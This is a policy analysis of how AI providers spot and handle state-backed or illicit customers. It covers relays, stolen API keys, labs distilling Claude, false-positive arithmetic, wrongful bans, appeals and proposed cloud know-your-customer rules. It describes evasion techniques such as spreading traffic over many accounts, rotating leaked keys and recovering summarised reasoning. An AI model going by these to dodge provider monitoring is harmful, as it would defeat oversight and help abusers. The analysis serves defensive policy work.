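Many people using a relay look like one customer, and the account's requests may not fit a single working day or purpose. A novelist, a programmer and a police analyst may all be using the same account. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, warns that this mixture can make malicious activity hard to detect.

A relay can also make one customer look like many. If it spreads its traffic evenly over 200 accounts, a customer who sends 400 requests a day will send only two through each account. A provider that examines accounts separately and needs 50 related requests to recognise a surveillance project would take 25 days to do so, almost as long as the 30 days that Anthropic keeps its records.

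Some operators deliberately mix traffic from different customers. Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder.

Providers can sometimes sort a relay's mixed traffic by project. Software that uses an API often resends the conversation so far with each request, so a provider can match the pieces of a conversation even when they arrive through different accounts. This works for long conversations if the provider has kept the text, but not for isolated questions.

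Traffic records from outside the provider reveal less. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic and received about 1.4 gigabytes back. It said the volume could fit large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the requests. Programming tools that resend long files would produce the same imbalance.

Payments are also hard to trace. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, some middlemen accept cryptocurrency without checking identity and then fund an ordinary account for the buyer, so the provider can trace the money only as far as the middleman. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of the 100 relay services it surveyed accept cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing such payments, also found that payments from wallets with suspected Chinese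 links rise after American companies release new models. It could not confirm why, and the rise may come partly from ordinary developers trying the new models.

### When the intermediary is an AI lab

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that two Chinese AI labs had relayed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot did this silently and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek identified customers using certain programming tools, including Claude Code, and sent some of their requests to Claude Opus. Both labs used the exchanges to train their models.

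Some of these customers were doing state work. The probable military user who thought Kimi was analysing surveillance footage had loaded video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities, to study one person's behaviour. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police. Their work included a tool that used national ID numbers to compare a person's movements with police records. DeepSeek also forwarded the work of an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, exposing working credentials for a Russian government database.

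These users did not know they were using Claude, so they were not evading Anthropic's checks. They might well have avoided an American model had they known. They should be counted separately from officials who seek Claude out. Banning the fraudulent accounts cuts off the lab's access to Claude, but the police engineers can carry on with DeepSeek's own model.

Anthropic does not fully explain how it traced the requests to the labs. An ordinary dishonest reseller seems unlikely to be responsible, because somebody replaced a cheap model with an expensive one, and such resellers profit by doing the reverse. The swap makes more sense for a lab that wants the expensive model's answers as training data.

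Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. The relay sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax created it to collect conversations for training. This is weak evidence, since a relay run only for profit could also specialize in American models, which customers in China cannot buy directly. Anthropic does not name the shell company, so outsiders cannot check who owns it.

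SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. This supports the developers' claim that such records have buyers. Checks on Claude accounts can miss a lab that buys transcripts, because it can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any queries. SenseTime did use Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

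Anthropic's account includes no replies from the four companies, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer The Next Web's questions about that month's US advisory on distillation.

### Stolen keys

Thieves who obtain an API key can sell it or use it to disguise their activity as its owner's. Companies often leak keys by leaving them in public code or mobile apps. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords.

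ShinyHunters affiliates also stole AI keys from companies they broke into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

A lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, worked for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist searched public software packages for keys and switched between those that worked, so the attacks blended into the key owners' normal traffic.

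Some criminals target systems that hold many keys. Microsoft (2026) described attacks on AI gateways, programs that companies use to manage access to several models, and warned that the attacks can expose the providers' keys. Other abuse requires no stolen key. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes that some resellers send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

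Relays can also harm their own customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap Claude access, sent the requests to another model, and stole its customers' Claude logins to sell to other relays. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 intermediaries, of which 18 misused credentials that passed through them and 9 inserted malicious commands.

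Because a stolen key belongs to an account with a legitimate history, a provider can notice when its use changes, for example from answering shoppers' questions to probing government networks. The provider can also contact the owner, who has good reason to help. Anthropic does not link any of these thieves to a state, but an espionage group could steal or buy keys in the same way.

### How banks handle customers they cannot see

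Banks have a similar problem in correspondent banking. A bank in Nairobi with no American branch can keep an account at a New York bank and use it to send dollar payments for its own customers. The New York bank knows the Nairobi bank, but not the customers whose money it is moving.

US law, mainly the USA PATRIOT Act, requires the New York bank to assess the foreign bank's business, its record and the quality of supervision in its home country. The New York bank must then monitor whether the payments fit what it expects. For certain high-risk banks, it must also identify the owners and ask whether the bank serves other foreign banks, which would add another layer of unseen customers. The New York bank may not open accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere and no regulated parent.

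The New York bank does not have to identify every customer of the Nairobi bank, but FATF, the standard-setting body, expects it to ask the Nairobi bank for more information when a payment looks unusual. US rules also require the sender's bank to pass on the sender's name, address and account number for transfers of $3,000 or more.

These duties often fall short. Deutsche Bank processed dollar payments for the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, which had handled vast sums of suspicious foreign money. In 2020 New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly for failing to monitor that relationship properly. Strict duties can also harm honest customers, since some large banks have closed correspondent accounts in poorer countries rather than bear the cost and risk of checking them.

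Most relay services would fail the first of these checks. Zhang and colleagues found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. In this respect, relays are more like shell banks than like the bank in Nairobi.

### Duties on resellers

AI providers could impose similar duties on the cloud companies, aggregators and other resellers they authorise. A contract could require each reseller to identify its customers, answer questions about suspicious requests and refuse to supply unvetted resellers. A company with a registered office and revenue to lose has a reason to comply. The provider would still have to check that it does, since Microsoft sold through resellers for years without always learning who the end customers were. Illicit relays don't sign these contracts, but stricter resellers would leave them fewer places to buy accounts.

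Resellers could also attach a code for the end user to each request, such as a scrambled username, so that the provider can tell users apart without learning their names. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs already have an optional field for this. If the codes are accurate, a provider could ban one user of an app without banning the others. A dishonest relay could send the same code for everybody or invent a new one for each request, but either might attract attention. For example, an account that reports a single user but sends requests in 12 languages at all hours probably has more than one user.

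### Making resale less profitable

Providers already forbid reselling keys, so a stronger approach is to make resale less profitable. They could offer less free credit and make flat-rate subscriptions harder to share, although this would also hurt the students and startups that the credits are meant to help. Okta recommends requiring a passkey to open an account, and it has not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. But Okta sells passkey systems, and fraudsters have little reason to defeat passkeys while so many sites do not require them.

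Anthropic has also tried to make relay logs less useful for training other models by having Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic says it is introducing further defences.

### China's objections to relays

The Chinese government has its own reasons to restrict relays. On June 8, 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays sell users' data to model makers, pass off weak models as strong ones, and install hidden software that gives criminals control of a user's device. It also said that relays may send data abroad without the required security assessment, which could expose state secrets. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) describes the warning as a caution to developers about grey-market platforms. China's internet regulator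 had already begun a nationwide campaign against abuses in AI services when the ministry issued it.

The ministry advised people to use authorised services and report any relay they suspected of stealing state secrets. Anthropic later reported that police and military data had reached Claude, which suggests the concern about secrets was justified, although in those cases well-known Chinese labs had forwarded the data.

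Running an unregistered AI service is illegal in China, but Qian found that most relays escaped punishment. Tougher enforcement would reduce the ordinary traffic that hides state-backed customers. It might not stop those customers, since the government that employs them also decides whom to prosecute.

### Cancelling leaked keys

Leaked keys are easier to deal with, because the provider and the key's owner both want to stop the thief. A provider can search public code for its keys and cancel any it finds. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens, so a copy left in an old app becomes useless. But the customer's software still needs a stored secret to request new tokens, and a thief who copies that secret can request them too.

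Cancelling a stolen login also fails if the thief still has access to the victim's computer. One criminal operation persuaded people to install fake versions of AI tools, including Claude Code. When a victim reset a stolen login, the fake tool sent the new one to the thieves.

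## Wrongly flagged customers and how to act on a flag

Cancelling a stolen key helps the key's owner, but closing a suspicious account is riskier because the customer may be who they say they are. Because state-backed customers are rare, most of the customers a check flags can be innocent even if the check is very accurate.

### Ten thousand wrong flags

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10 million accounts and that states run 500 of them. The base rate, or the share of accounts that are state-run, is then 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that an automated check catches 90 percent of the state-run accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

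The check flags 450 state-run accounts and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or 0.1 percent of the nearly 10 million legitimate accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are state-run, is 450 ÷ 10,450, or about 4 percent. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 22 legitimate customers for each state-run account.

The provider could instead run a second check on the flagged accounts. Suppose this check is independent of the first and keeps 80 percent of the correct flags but only 1 percent of the wrong ones.

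| Stage | State-run accounts | Legitimate accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 500 | 9,999,500 | 0.005% |
| Flagged by the first check | 450 | About 10,000 | 4% |
| Flagged by both checks | 360 | About 100 | 78% |

Most flags are now correct, but the provider has missed 140 of the 500 state-run accounts and still suspects 100 legitimate customers.

These results depend heavily on the base rate, which no provider knows. At the same error rates, the first check alone would have a precision of 31 percent if states ran 5,000 of the accounts, but less than half a percent if they ran only 50.

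### Two checks that both rest on nationality

The second check helps so much only because it is independent of the first, which means it must be no more likely to flag a legitimate customer whom the first check flagged than one whom the first check cleared.

Suppose instead that the first check looks for signs of a Russian connection, such as prompts in Russian or a Russian phone number, and the second looks for a Russian passport. The passport check might flag only 1 percent of legitimate customers overall. But most of the 10,000 people whom the first check wrongly flagged would be Russian, so the passport check might flag 90 percent of them. That would leave 9,000 wrong flags and 360 correct ones, a precision of just under 4 percent.

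The flags would be slightly less reliable than after one check, but the provider would see that both checks flagged the same 9,360 accounts and might feel confident enough to ban them all. A useful second check has to separate Russians who work for their government from Russians who do not. Evidence such as a report addressed to an official might do this. The passport check could also miss the more careful operators, who can borrow an Indonesian villager's identity.

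### Russian and Chinese passport holders

On October 1, 2026, Claude users in Russia began reporting that their accounts had been blocked, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). These users included the head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so its rules probably justified these bans. But nothing in the article suggests that either customer worked for the state. Because a flag can correctly identify a customer's region but wrongly suggest state backing, a provider needs a separate error rate for each.

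The complaints later in the month are harder to judge because they came from Russians living abroad. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He had a four-year visa and a paid subscription. Anthropic blocked his account immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport, two days after charging him. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

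One of them, in Georgia, published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had reviewed them. The letter did not name a violation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is authentic, or that nationality alone caused the bans.

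The timing is the best evidence that the passports mattered. If the accounts closed within moments of the upload, nobody had time to weigh the document against other evidence. But people who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so complaints cannot show how often Russians fail. Some customers have kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, which suggests there is no automatic ban on everyone from an unsupported region. Others have lost theirs. EconoTimes describes one subscriber who said that a review had accepted a Chinese passport but that access ended later.

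Anthropic's rules do not mention nationality, and the company had not commented on the Russian complaints when Meduza published its report. An earlier statement by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic may explain part of the pattern. According to the Miami Herald, he said that the identity checks applied only to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. If this was still true in October, Anthropic had flagged the Russians' accounts before they uploaded anything, perhaps because they had opened the accounts in Russia or used a VPN. But the Miami Herald also notes that Anthropic's published policy allows checks for many other reasons.

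Users also circulate false reports of bans. One widely shared notice told a user that Anthropic had banned them and reported them to the authorities. Anthropic said the notice was not real, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic: Viral Claude "Banned and reported to authorities" message isn't real*.

### Slack's bans

The workplace chat company Slack made a similar mistake in December 2018, when it updated its software for complying with US sanctions. It closed the accounts of people in Finland, Canada and the United States who had hardly any remaining ties to Iran, according to SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018). Some had only visited Iran or North Korea. One woman said she lost her account because of a legal trip to Cuba many years earlier, and a doctoral student in Canada blamed his Iranian ethnicity.

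Two days after the update, Slack apologised in *An apology and an update* (2018). It attributed the closures to mistakes in how it applied location information and denied having blocked anyone because of nationality. The denial and the complaints can both be accurate, because a rule about location can mainly affect one nationality. For example, people who log in from Tehran during a family visit are mostly of Iranian descent.

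Slack restored most of the accounts and said it would soon block connections from sanctioned countries instead of banning the people who made them, according to Engadget's *Slack apologizes for 'mistakenly' banning people who had visited Iran* (2018). A traveller could then log in again after leaving the country. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical Danish student would lose access to Claude during her term in Shanghai and regain it in Copenhagen. Blocking connections doesn't stop customers who use a VPN, but it does much less harm to those who are wrongly flagged.

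### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership turned him down because it believed he was on a government terrorist list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His name merely resembled one on OFAC's sanctions list.

The mistake came from Name Screen, a service that the credit bureau TransUnion offered to businesses. It compared credit applicants' first and last names with those on the list, and marked any match on the credit report as a "potential match". The U.S. Supreme Court noted that TransUnion compared nothing else, so the service flagged thousands of law-abiding Americans. When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion wrote to him about the match but didn't explain how to remove it, according to the privacy group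 EPIC.

Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of a class of 8,185 people, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A jury awarded the class about $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to $40 million. The Supreme Court then overturned the award. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had given to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm, according to the Los Angeles Times. The other 6,332 also had alerts in their files but could not sue for damages over them.

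The case shows that a company receiving a flag may treat it as more certain than the sender did. TransUnion had reported only a possible match, but the dealership treated it as a reason to refuse the sale. An AI provider that warns a competitor about a customer runs the same risk unless the warning states how confident the provider is and why.

### Banks that drop whole groups

Some banks avoid having to tell good customers from bad ones by closing the accounts of a whole group, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money to their families. Dahabshiil won a temporary injunction, but Barclays did not have to show that any particular firm had laundered money before deciding to leave the business.

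It can make sense for a bank to turn away money-transfer firms, because each one brings in modest fees while a single failure could lead to a very large fine. An AI provider may reason the same way about Russians living abroad, since reviewing each account could cost more than the subscriptions bring in.

The result is poor for the wider aim of finding state-backed customers. Families still need to send money, and programmers still want to use the model. If the programmers turn to relay services, they add to the innocent traffic in which state-backed customers can hide.

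### What wrong flags cost

Losing a subscription is often the least harmful consequence for a customer. EconoTimes reported that Claude users, in posts dated November 11, described new identity prompts and interruptions to their work in Claude Code. Some also said that they could not change the document type they had selected, or that support pages kept redirecting them.

A company can lose access for its whole staff. In a Hacker News post titled *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a firm that apparently works in agriculture said that Anthropic had suspended its entire team and, a day and a half later, had not answered its appeal. The firm's separate API account kept working and was billed for renewal, but its administrators could not view the billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. The post gives only the firm's side.

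The firm did not know what had caused the ban and wondered whether it was conversations about fertiliser or GPS satellites. Unexplained bans can make even customers who never lose an account wary of asking ordinary questions.

A provider that wrongly cuts off good customers loses revenue and may send them to a competitor. A Beijing founder who lost access to Claude Code in April moved to OpenAI's Codex within days, according to The Information, although he was in an unsupported region, so cutting him off may not have been a mistake.

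A provider can also ban too few customers because it wants to keep their revenue. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that about 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its policies or terms. Huxiu calculates that this is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The figure covers violations of every kind, but it shows how much a provider can earn from violators when it acts late.

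Wrongful flags harm research because scholars of espionage, propaganda or weapons ask many of the same questions as the people they study. Foreign scientists are also at risk, since their nationality and a technical subject may be enough to get them flagged. A ban mid-project can leave a researcher unable to repeat an experiment on the same model.

### Choosing a response

A provider can respond to a flagged account in several ways short of closing it. Stronger responses should require better evidence, because they do more harm if the customer is innocent. The table gives a reasonable standard of evidence for each response.

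| Response | Evidence it needs | What an innocent customer loses | What a state-backed operator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for identity | A single unusual signal | A few minutes and some privacy | That the account may have attracted attention |
| Limit capabilities | Risky requests with no stated purpose that explains them | Some functions, until a review | Which requests caused concern, if the provider explains |
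| Watch quietly | Signals that a reviewer can test against the account's records | Privacy, without knowing it | Nothing |
| Ban | Several independent signals, or clear proof of a broken rule | Access, and perhaps work in progress | That it needs new accounts |
| Tell other providers | Enough for a ban, plus details that the others can check themselves | Possibly access elsewhere | Nothing, until the others act |
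| Tell the authorities | Specific evidence of a crime or of danger to somebody | Possibly an investigation | Usually nothing |

A simple formula shows why the standards differ. Let *p* be the probability that an account is state-run, *h* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of the response to a customer who is innocent. The expected benefit exceeds the expected cost when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as:

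*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*)

If closing a state-run account prevents ten times as much harm as a wrongful ban causes, a ban is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent. In the illustrative example, the 4 percent precision of the first check would not justify a ban, but the 78 percent precision of both checks would. If a request for identity harms an innocent customer a hundredth as much as a ban and prevents a tenth as much harm, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1 percent, so the provider could reasonably send one to everyone the first check flagged.

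The ratios are invented, and real harms vary widely. A provider should need less evidence to cut off an account that is breaking into a hospital's systems than one that is summarising newspapers. A ban also does less good if the operator soon comes back. If half of the harm moves to another account, *h* falls from ten to five and the threshold for a ban rises to 17 percent. The formula also treats harm to innocent people as acceptable whenever the expected benefit of a ban is greater. The people harmed may not agree, which is one reason to offer appeals even when overall precision is high.

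Limiting capabilities suits customers whose requests are more worrying than their identity. A provider could let a flagged account keep writing and translating but refuse to help it with software exploits. Doing this secretly avoids alerting a state-backed operator, but an innocent customer cannot tell why the answers have become worse. A researcher might publish results about one model without knowing that a weaker model produced them. After a backlash over silent downgrades in June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

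Quietly monitoring flagged accounts can intrude on many innocent customers, even though they notice nothing. If staff read the conversations of all 10,450 flagged accounts in the example, about 10,000 of the people whose messages they read will be innocent. At 15 minutes an account, the reading would take about 2,600 hours, or a little over a year for one analyst, which is affordable. Privacy is therefore a better reason than cost to let software narrow the group before anyone reads the text.

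### Banning at once or watching to learn more

An immediate ban stops the account from doing further harm. If an operator is stealing data or tracking a dissident, each extra day spent investigating can hurt someone who never agreed to that risk. A provider that keeps serving a customer it believes is under sanctions may also break the law, and it would struggle to explain the delay if the victims found out.

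But the operator learns from a ban that the provider has noticed. If one person runs 20 accounts and the provider knows about only one, closing it leaves 19 in use and gives the operator a reason to disguise them better. Alibaba, for example, had a second pool of accounts ready when Anthropic closed the first.

Leaving a flagged account open can also produce much better evidence. OpenAI's best evidence about the campaign against Sanae Takaichi came from a status report that the user gave ChatGPT about two weeks after ChatGPT had refused to help plan the campaign. If OpenAI had banned the user after that refusal, it would not have seen the report. OpenAI has not said that it left the account open on purpose, and this user was unusually careless, so most operators will reveal less.

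Watching a flagged account instead of banning it is easiest to defend when the model is already refusing the harmful part of the work, as ChatGPT did here, because investigators can learn from the account without helping its operator. The case for watching is weakest when the account is attacking someone in real time. Anthropic took a middle course with GTG-1002, banning accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation.

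A provider can reduce the risk of watching an account indefinitely by setting a deadline at the start and deciding in advance what will end the observation early, such as evidence of a new victim. Someone outside the investigation should approve any extension, since investigators nearly always have more to learn. Most wrong flags should also become apparent during this period. If the account's records suggest an ordinary business after ten days, the provider can drop the flag without the customer ever losing access.

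### Telling other providers

An operator who loses a Claude account can open a ChatGPT account the same day, so providers have good reason to warn each other. In its September 2026 misuse cases, Anthropic reported sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". It did not say how it decided when sharing was appropriate or how many customers' details it passed on.

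The safest things to share are technical details that the other company can compare with its own records, such as a web domain, a malicious file or the text of a private prompt template. If OpenAI finds the same template in an account that also shows signs of state work, it has learned something Anthropic did not know. But a ban that OpenAI imposes only because Anthropic did adds no evidence, so Anthropic should not treat it as confirmation. Otherwise, a customer could lose access everywhere because one company flagged them by mistake.

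In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from volunteering the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions apply if the customer consents, if the disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, or if the disclosure is to the government and someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Providers may generally share account records, such as names and login addresses, with other companies, but may not volunteer them to the government outside similar exceptions. The Act predates chatbots, and how far it covers them is unsettled.

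A 2015 US law on sharing cybersecurity information protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyber threat. They must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. The protection ends if Congress stops renewing the law. The law was also written for hacking, so it is poorly suited to cases involving a propaganda office or a surveillance contractor. Banks have broader protection when they share suspicions about money laundering.

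European data protection law applies to customers in the European Union. A provider needs a lawful ground for sharing personal data, such as a legitimate interest that the customer's rights do not outweigh. It may share only what the purpose requires, and it normally has to tell people what it does with their data. Stricter rules cover data about criminal offences, so sharing a list of named people it suspects of espionage would be much harder to justify than sharing a list of web domains.

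Competition law usually allows companies to exchange security information, but rivals who agree to refuse the same customers may face accusations of a boycott. Each provider has less legal risk if it makes its own decision from its own evidence.

Anthropic also promises users that their identity documents stay between them, Persona and Anthropic unless the law requires disclosure. So it cannot send a suspicious passport to OpenAI, even if OpenAI has seen the same face under another name.

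### Telling the authorities

Governments can do things that a provider cannot, such as warning a victim's embassy or obtaining a bank's records. A provider can often help them without naming the customer, for example by describing an attack method or listing the organisations at risk. When it names someone, it should separate what it saw from what it inferred, because an official may read "possible contractor for a foreign service" as fact, much as the car dealership misread TransUnion's alert.

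Wrongly reporting a customer has more serious consequences than wrongly banning one. The customer may face questions at a border or lose a visa or a security clearance, and may never learn why. The danger is greater if the report reaches a government that persecutes its critics, since the customer may be a dissident who was researching that government. Banks that file suspicious activity reports have legal protection and a standard procedure, while AI providers decide case by case.

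### Appeals

An appeal lets a wrongly flagged customer supply evidence that the provider lacked. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned Claude users who log in to appeal can also delete their account or export their data, though the type of violation may restrict what they can export. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review from the same screen. Replies are taking longer than normal, according to the page.

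Anthropic can also warn users before banning them. For API customers, it bases warnings on the level of violations across the whole account, so an app maker may be warned because of its own customers' behaviour. Anyone who thinks a warning is mistaken can email Anthropic.

An appeal is of little use if the customer does not know what to disprove. The Russian in Georgia who received the letter about "signals" could have sent Anthropic a lease or a contract with a Georgian employer, but he could not tell whether his location was the problem. But if providers explained their flags in full, evaders would learn which signals to change. Providers could instead name the rule without revealing the signals, for instance by telling the customer that the account appears to belong to somebody in an unsupported region. The customer could then send evidence of residence, which a passport does not provide.

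Naming the rule would also expose some odd decisions. Huxiu describes a user in mainland China who had expected for more than a year to lose Claude because of the regional ban, and who at first wrote only in English as a precaution. Anthropic closed his account because its system classified him as under 18. If he was an adult, the stated reason was wrong, but the regional ban still made him ineligible for an account.

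A customer's written explanation is weak evidence, and documents that a reviewer can check are more useful. Since at least August 2024, Chinese users have shared a template for appeals to Anthropic, with advice on how to explain unusual logins. An honest customer might copy the template for help with English, so using it does not prove guilt.

### What the published totals show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months. The table draws on Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), its January 2026 and August 2025 editions, and the earlier *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the rounded totals.

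| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

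In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The totals cannot show why appeals succeeded more often. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or found it easier to clear people once they could prove their identity.

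Appeals also do not show how often bans are wrong. Anthropic overturned 0.37 percent of its bans, but more than 96 percent of banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have been innocent people who gave up or went elsewhere. If bans without an appeal were wrong as often as bans with one, Anthropic would have closed about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. That estimate is probably far too high, because somebody who opens accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal each ban. The true number could be almost anywhere between the number of bans overturned and 1.2 million, or lower than the number overturned if some appeals fooled the reviewers.

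Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so they combine spammers, children, users in unsupported regions and suspected spies. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a more detailed report, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that the Act applies to.

### Measuring the error rate

To disclose its error rate, a provider would first have to publish the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for each rule. Breaking these figures down by the country that issued the identity document would show whether Russian and Chinese passport holders living in supported countries lose their accounts more often than other residents. The provider should also publish how many accounts it flagged but did not ban, since those customers may have lost functions or privacy.

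Next, reviewers who did not make the original decisions would have to re-examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found 30 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the error rate would be about 3 percent, plus or minus roughly one percentage point. Bans of suspected state-backed customers are such a small share of the total that they need their own sample. The reviewers would also have to say when the evidence did not settle a case, because a provider rarely learns for certain who a banned customer was.

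Random sampling will not reveal how many state-backed customers the checks miss. In the illustrative example, 140 state-run accounts remain undetected among about 10 million. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain 0.14 of them on average, so reviewers would most likely find none.

A provider could test for misses by planting accounts that imitate state-backed customers, as Findley and colleagues did when they posed as risky clients to test company providers. It would tell only a few people about the test and count how many of the planted accounts its staff and software found. To measure wrongful flags, it could also include ordinary-looking accounts held by Russian or Chinese volunteers in supported countries. The results would depend on how closely the planted accounts resembled those of real operators, so outsiders who have experience with such operators should design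 them. The provider could then publish the success rate without revealing which signals exposed the accounts.

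## What governments have required so far

Nearly all the customer checks that AI providers run are voluntary. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making similar checks compulsory for cloud companies, which rent out computers and storage over the internet. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed two presidential orders. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden signed the second in 2023, adding a concern about foreigners who rent computing power to train dangerous AI models.

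### Checks on foreign cloud customers

Cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details and network addresses. They would have had to verify the identities of only their foreign customers, using documents or other evidence to form a "reasonable belief" about who each one was. Commerce left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

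Exempting Americans left a gap because companies would have had to identify foreign customers largely from what customers told them. A North Korean worker with a stolen American identity and a laptop in Arizona would have looked American and avoided verification. The Commerce Department asked the public whether the information customers provided was enough to tell foreigners from Americans.

The companies would have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a corporate customer or had substantial control over it. The rule for US banks is similar, so the companies would again not have had to identify the four invented shareholders behind the Singapore software firm unless one of them had substantial control.

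The proposal would also have allowed American cloud companies to supply foreign resellers only if the resellers ran checks to the same standard. A company that received evidence that a reseller was not doing so would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Cloud companies would also have had to tell Commerce each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and what they had done about it.

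A separate duty would have required cloud companies to report, within 15 days, any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and its owners, and given the expected dates, the estimated number of calculations and the type of chip. Commerce had not yet decided how large a model had to be for the duty to apply. It defined knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", so a company could not have protected itself by choosing not to ask.

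Civil penalties could have reached $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Anyone who broke the rules wilfully could have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

Even so, the rule probably would not have covered most customers of Claude and ChatGPT. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, whereas someone who sends Claude a question is using a model that Anthropic has already set up. The Chinese security bureau that wrote briefings on dissidents, for example, did not need to rent a server or train a model. The rule probably would have covered foreign customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, because they need an Amazon cloud account.

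### Objections to the cloud proposal

The Commerce Department had heard many of the objections in 2021, when it asked for comments on an early outline. Some of the 21 commenters doubted that the checks would work, since skilled hackers can get past identity verification. Others warned that the threat of account bans would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud providers. Several wanted companies to adapt their checks to the risk, as banks do, and the department largely agreed.

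The industry group i2Coalition argued in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that cloud companies should be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. Companies would then not have to inspect their customers' work, but a customer with something to hide could sign a false statement.

Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It could not put a precise value on the benefits either.

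The Commerce Department's proposed rule has not become law, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. Trump's own 2021 order is still in place. A March 2026 White House notice lists it among the steps taken under a national emergency over cyberattacks, which Trump extended for another year. Commerce could therefore still make cloud companies verify foreign customers, but it would need a new basis for the other duties.

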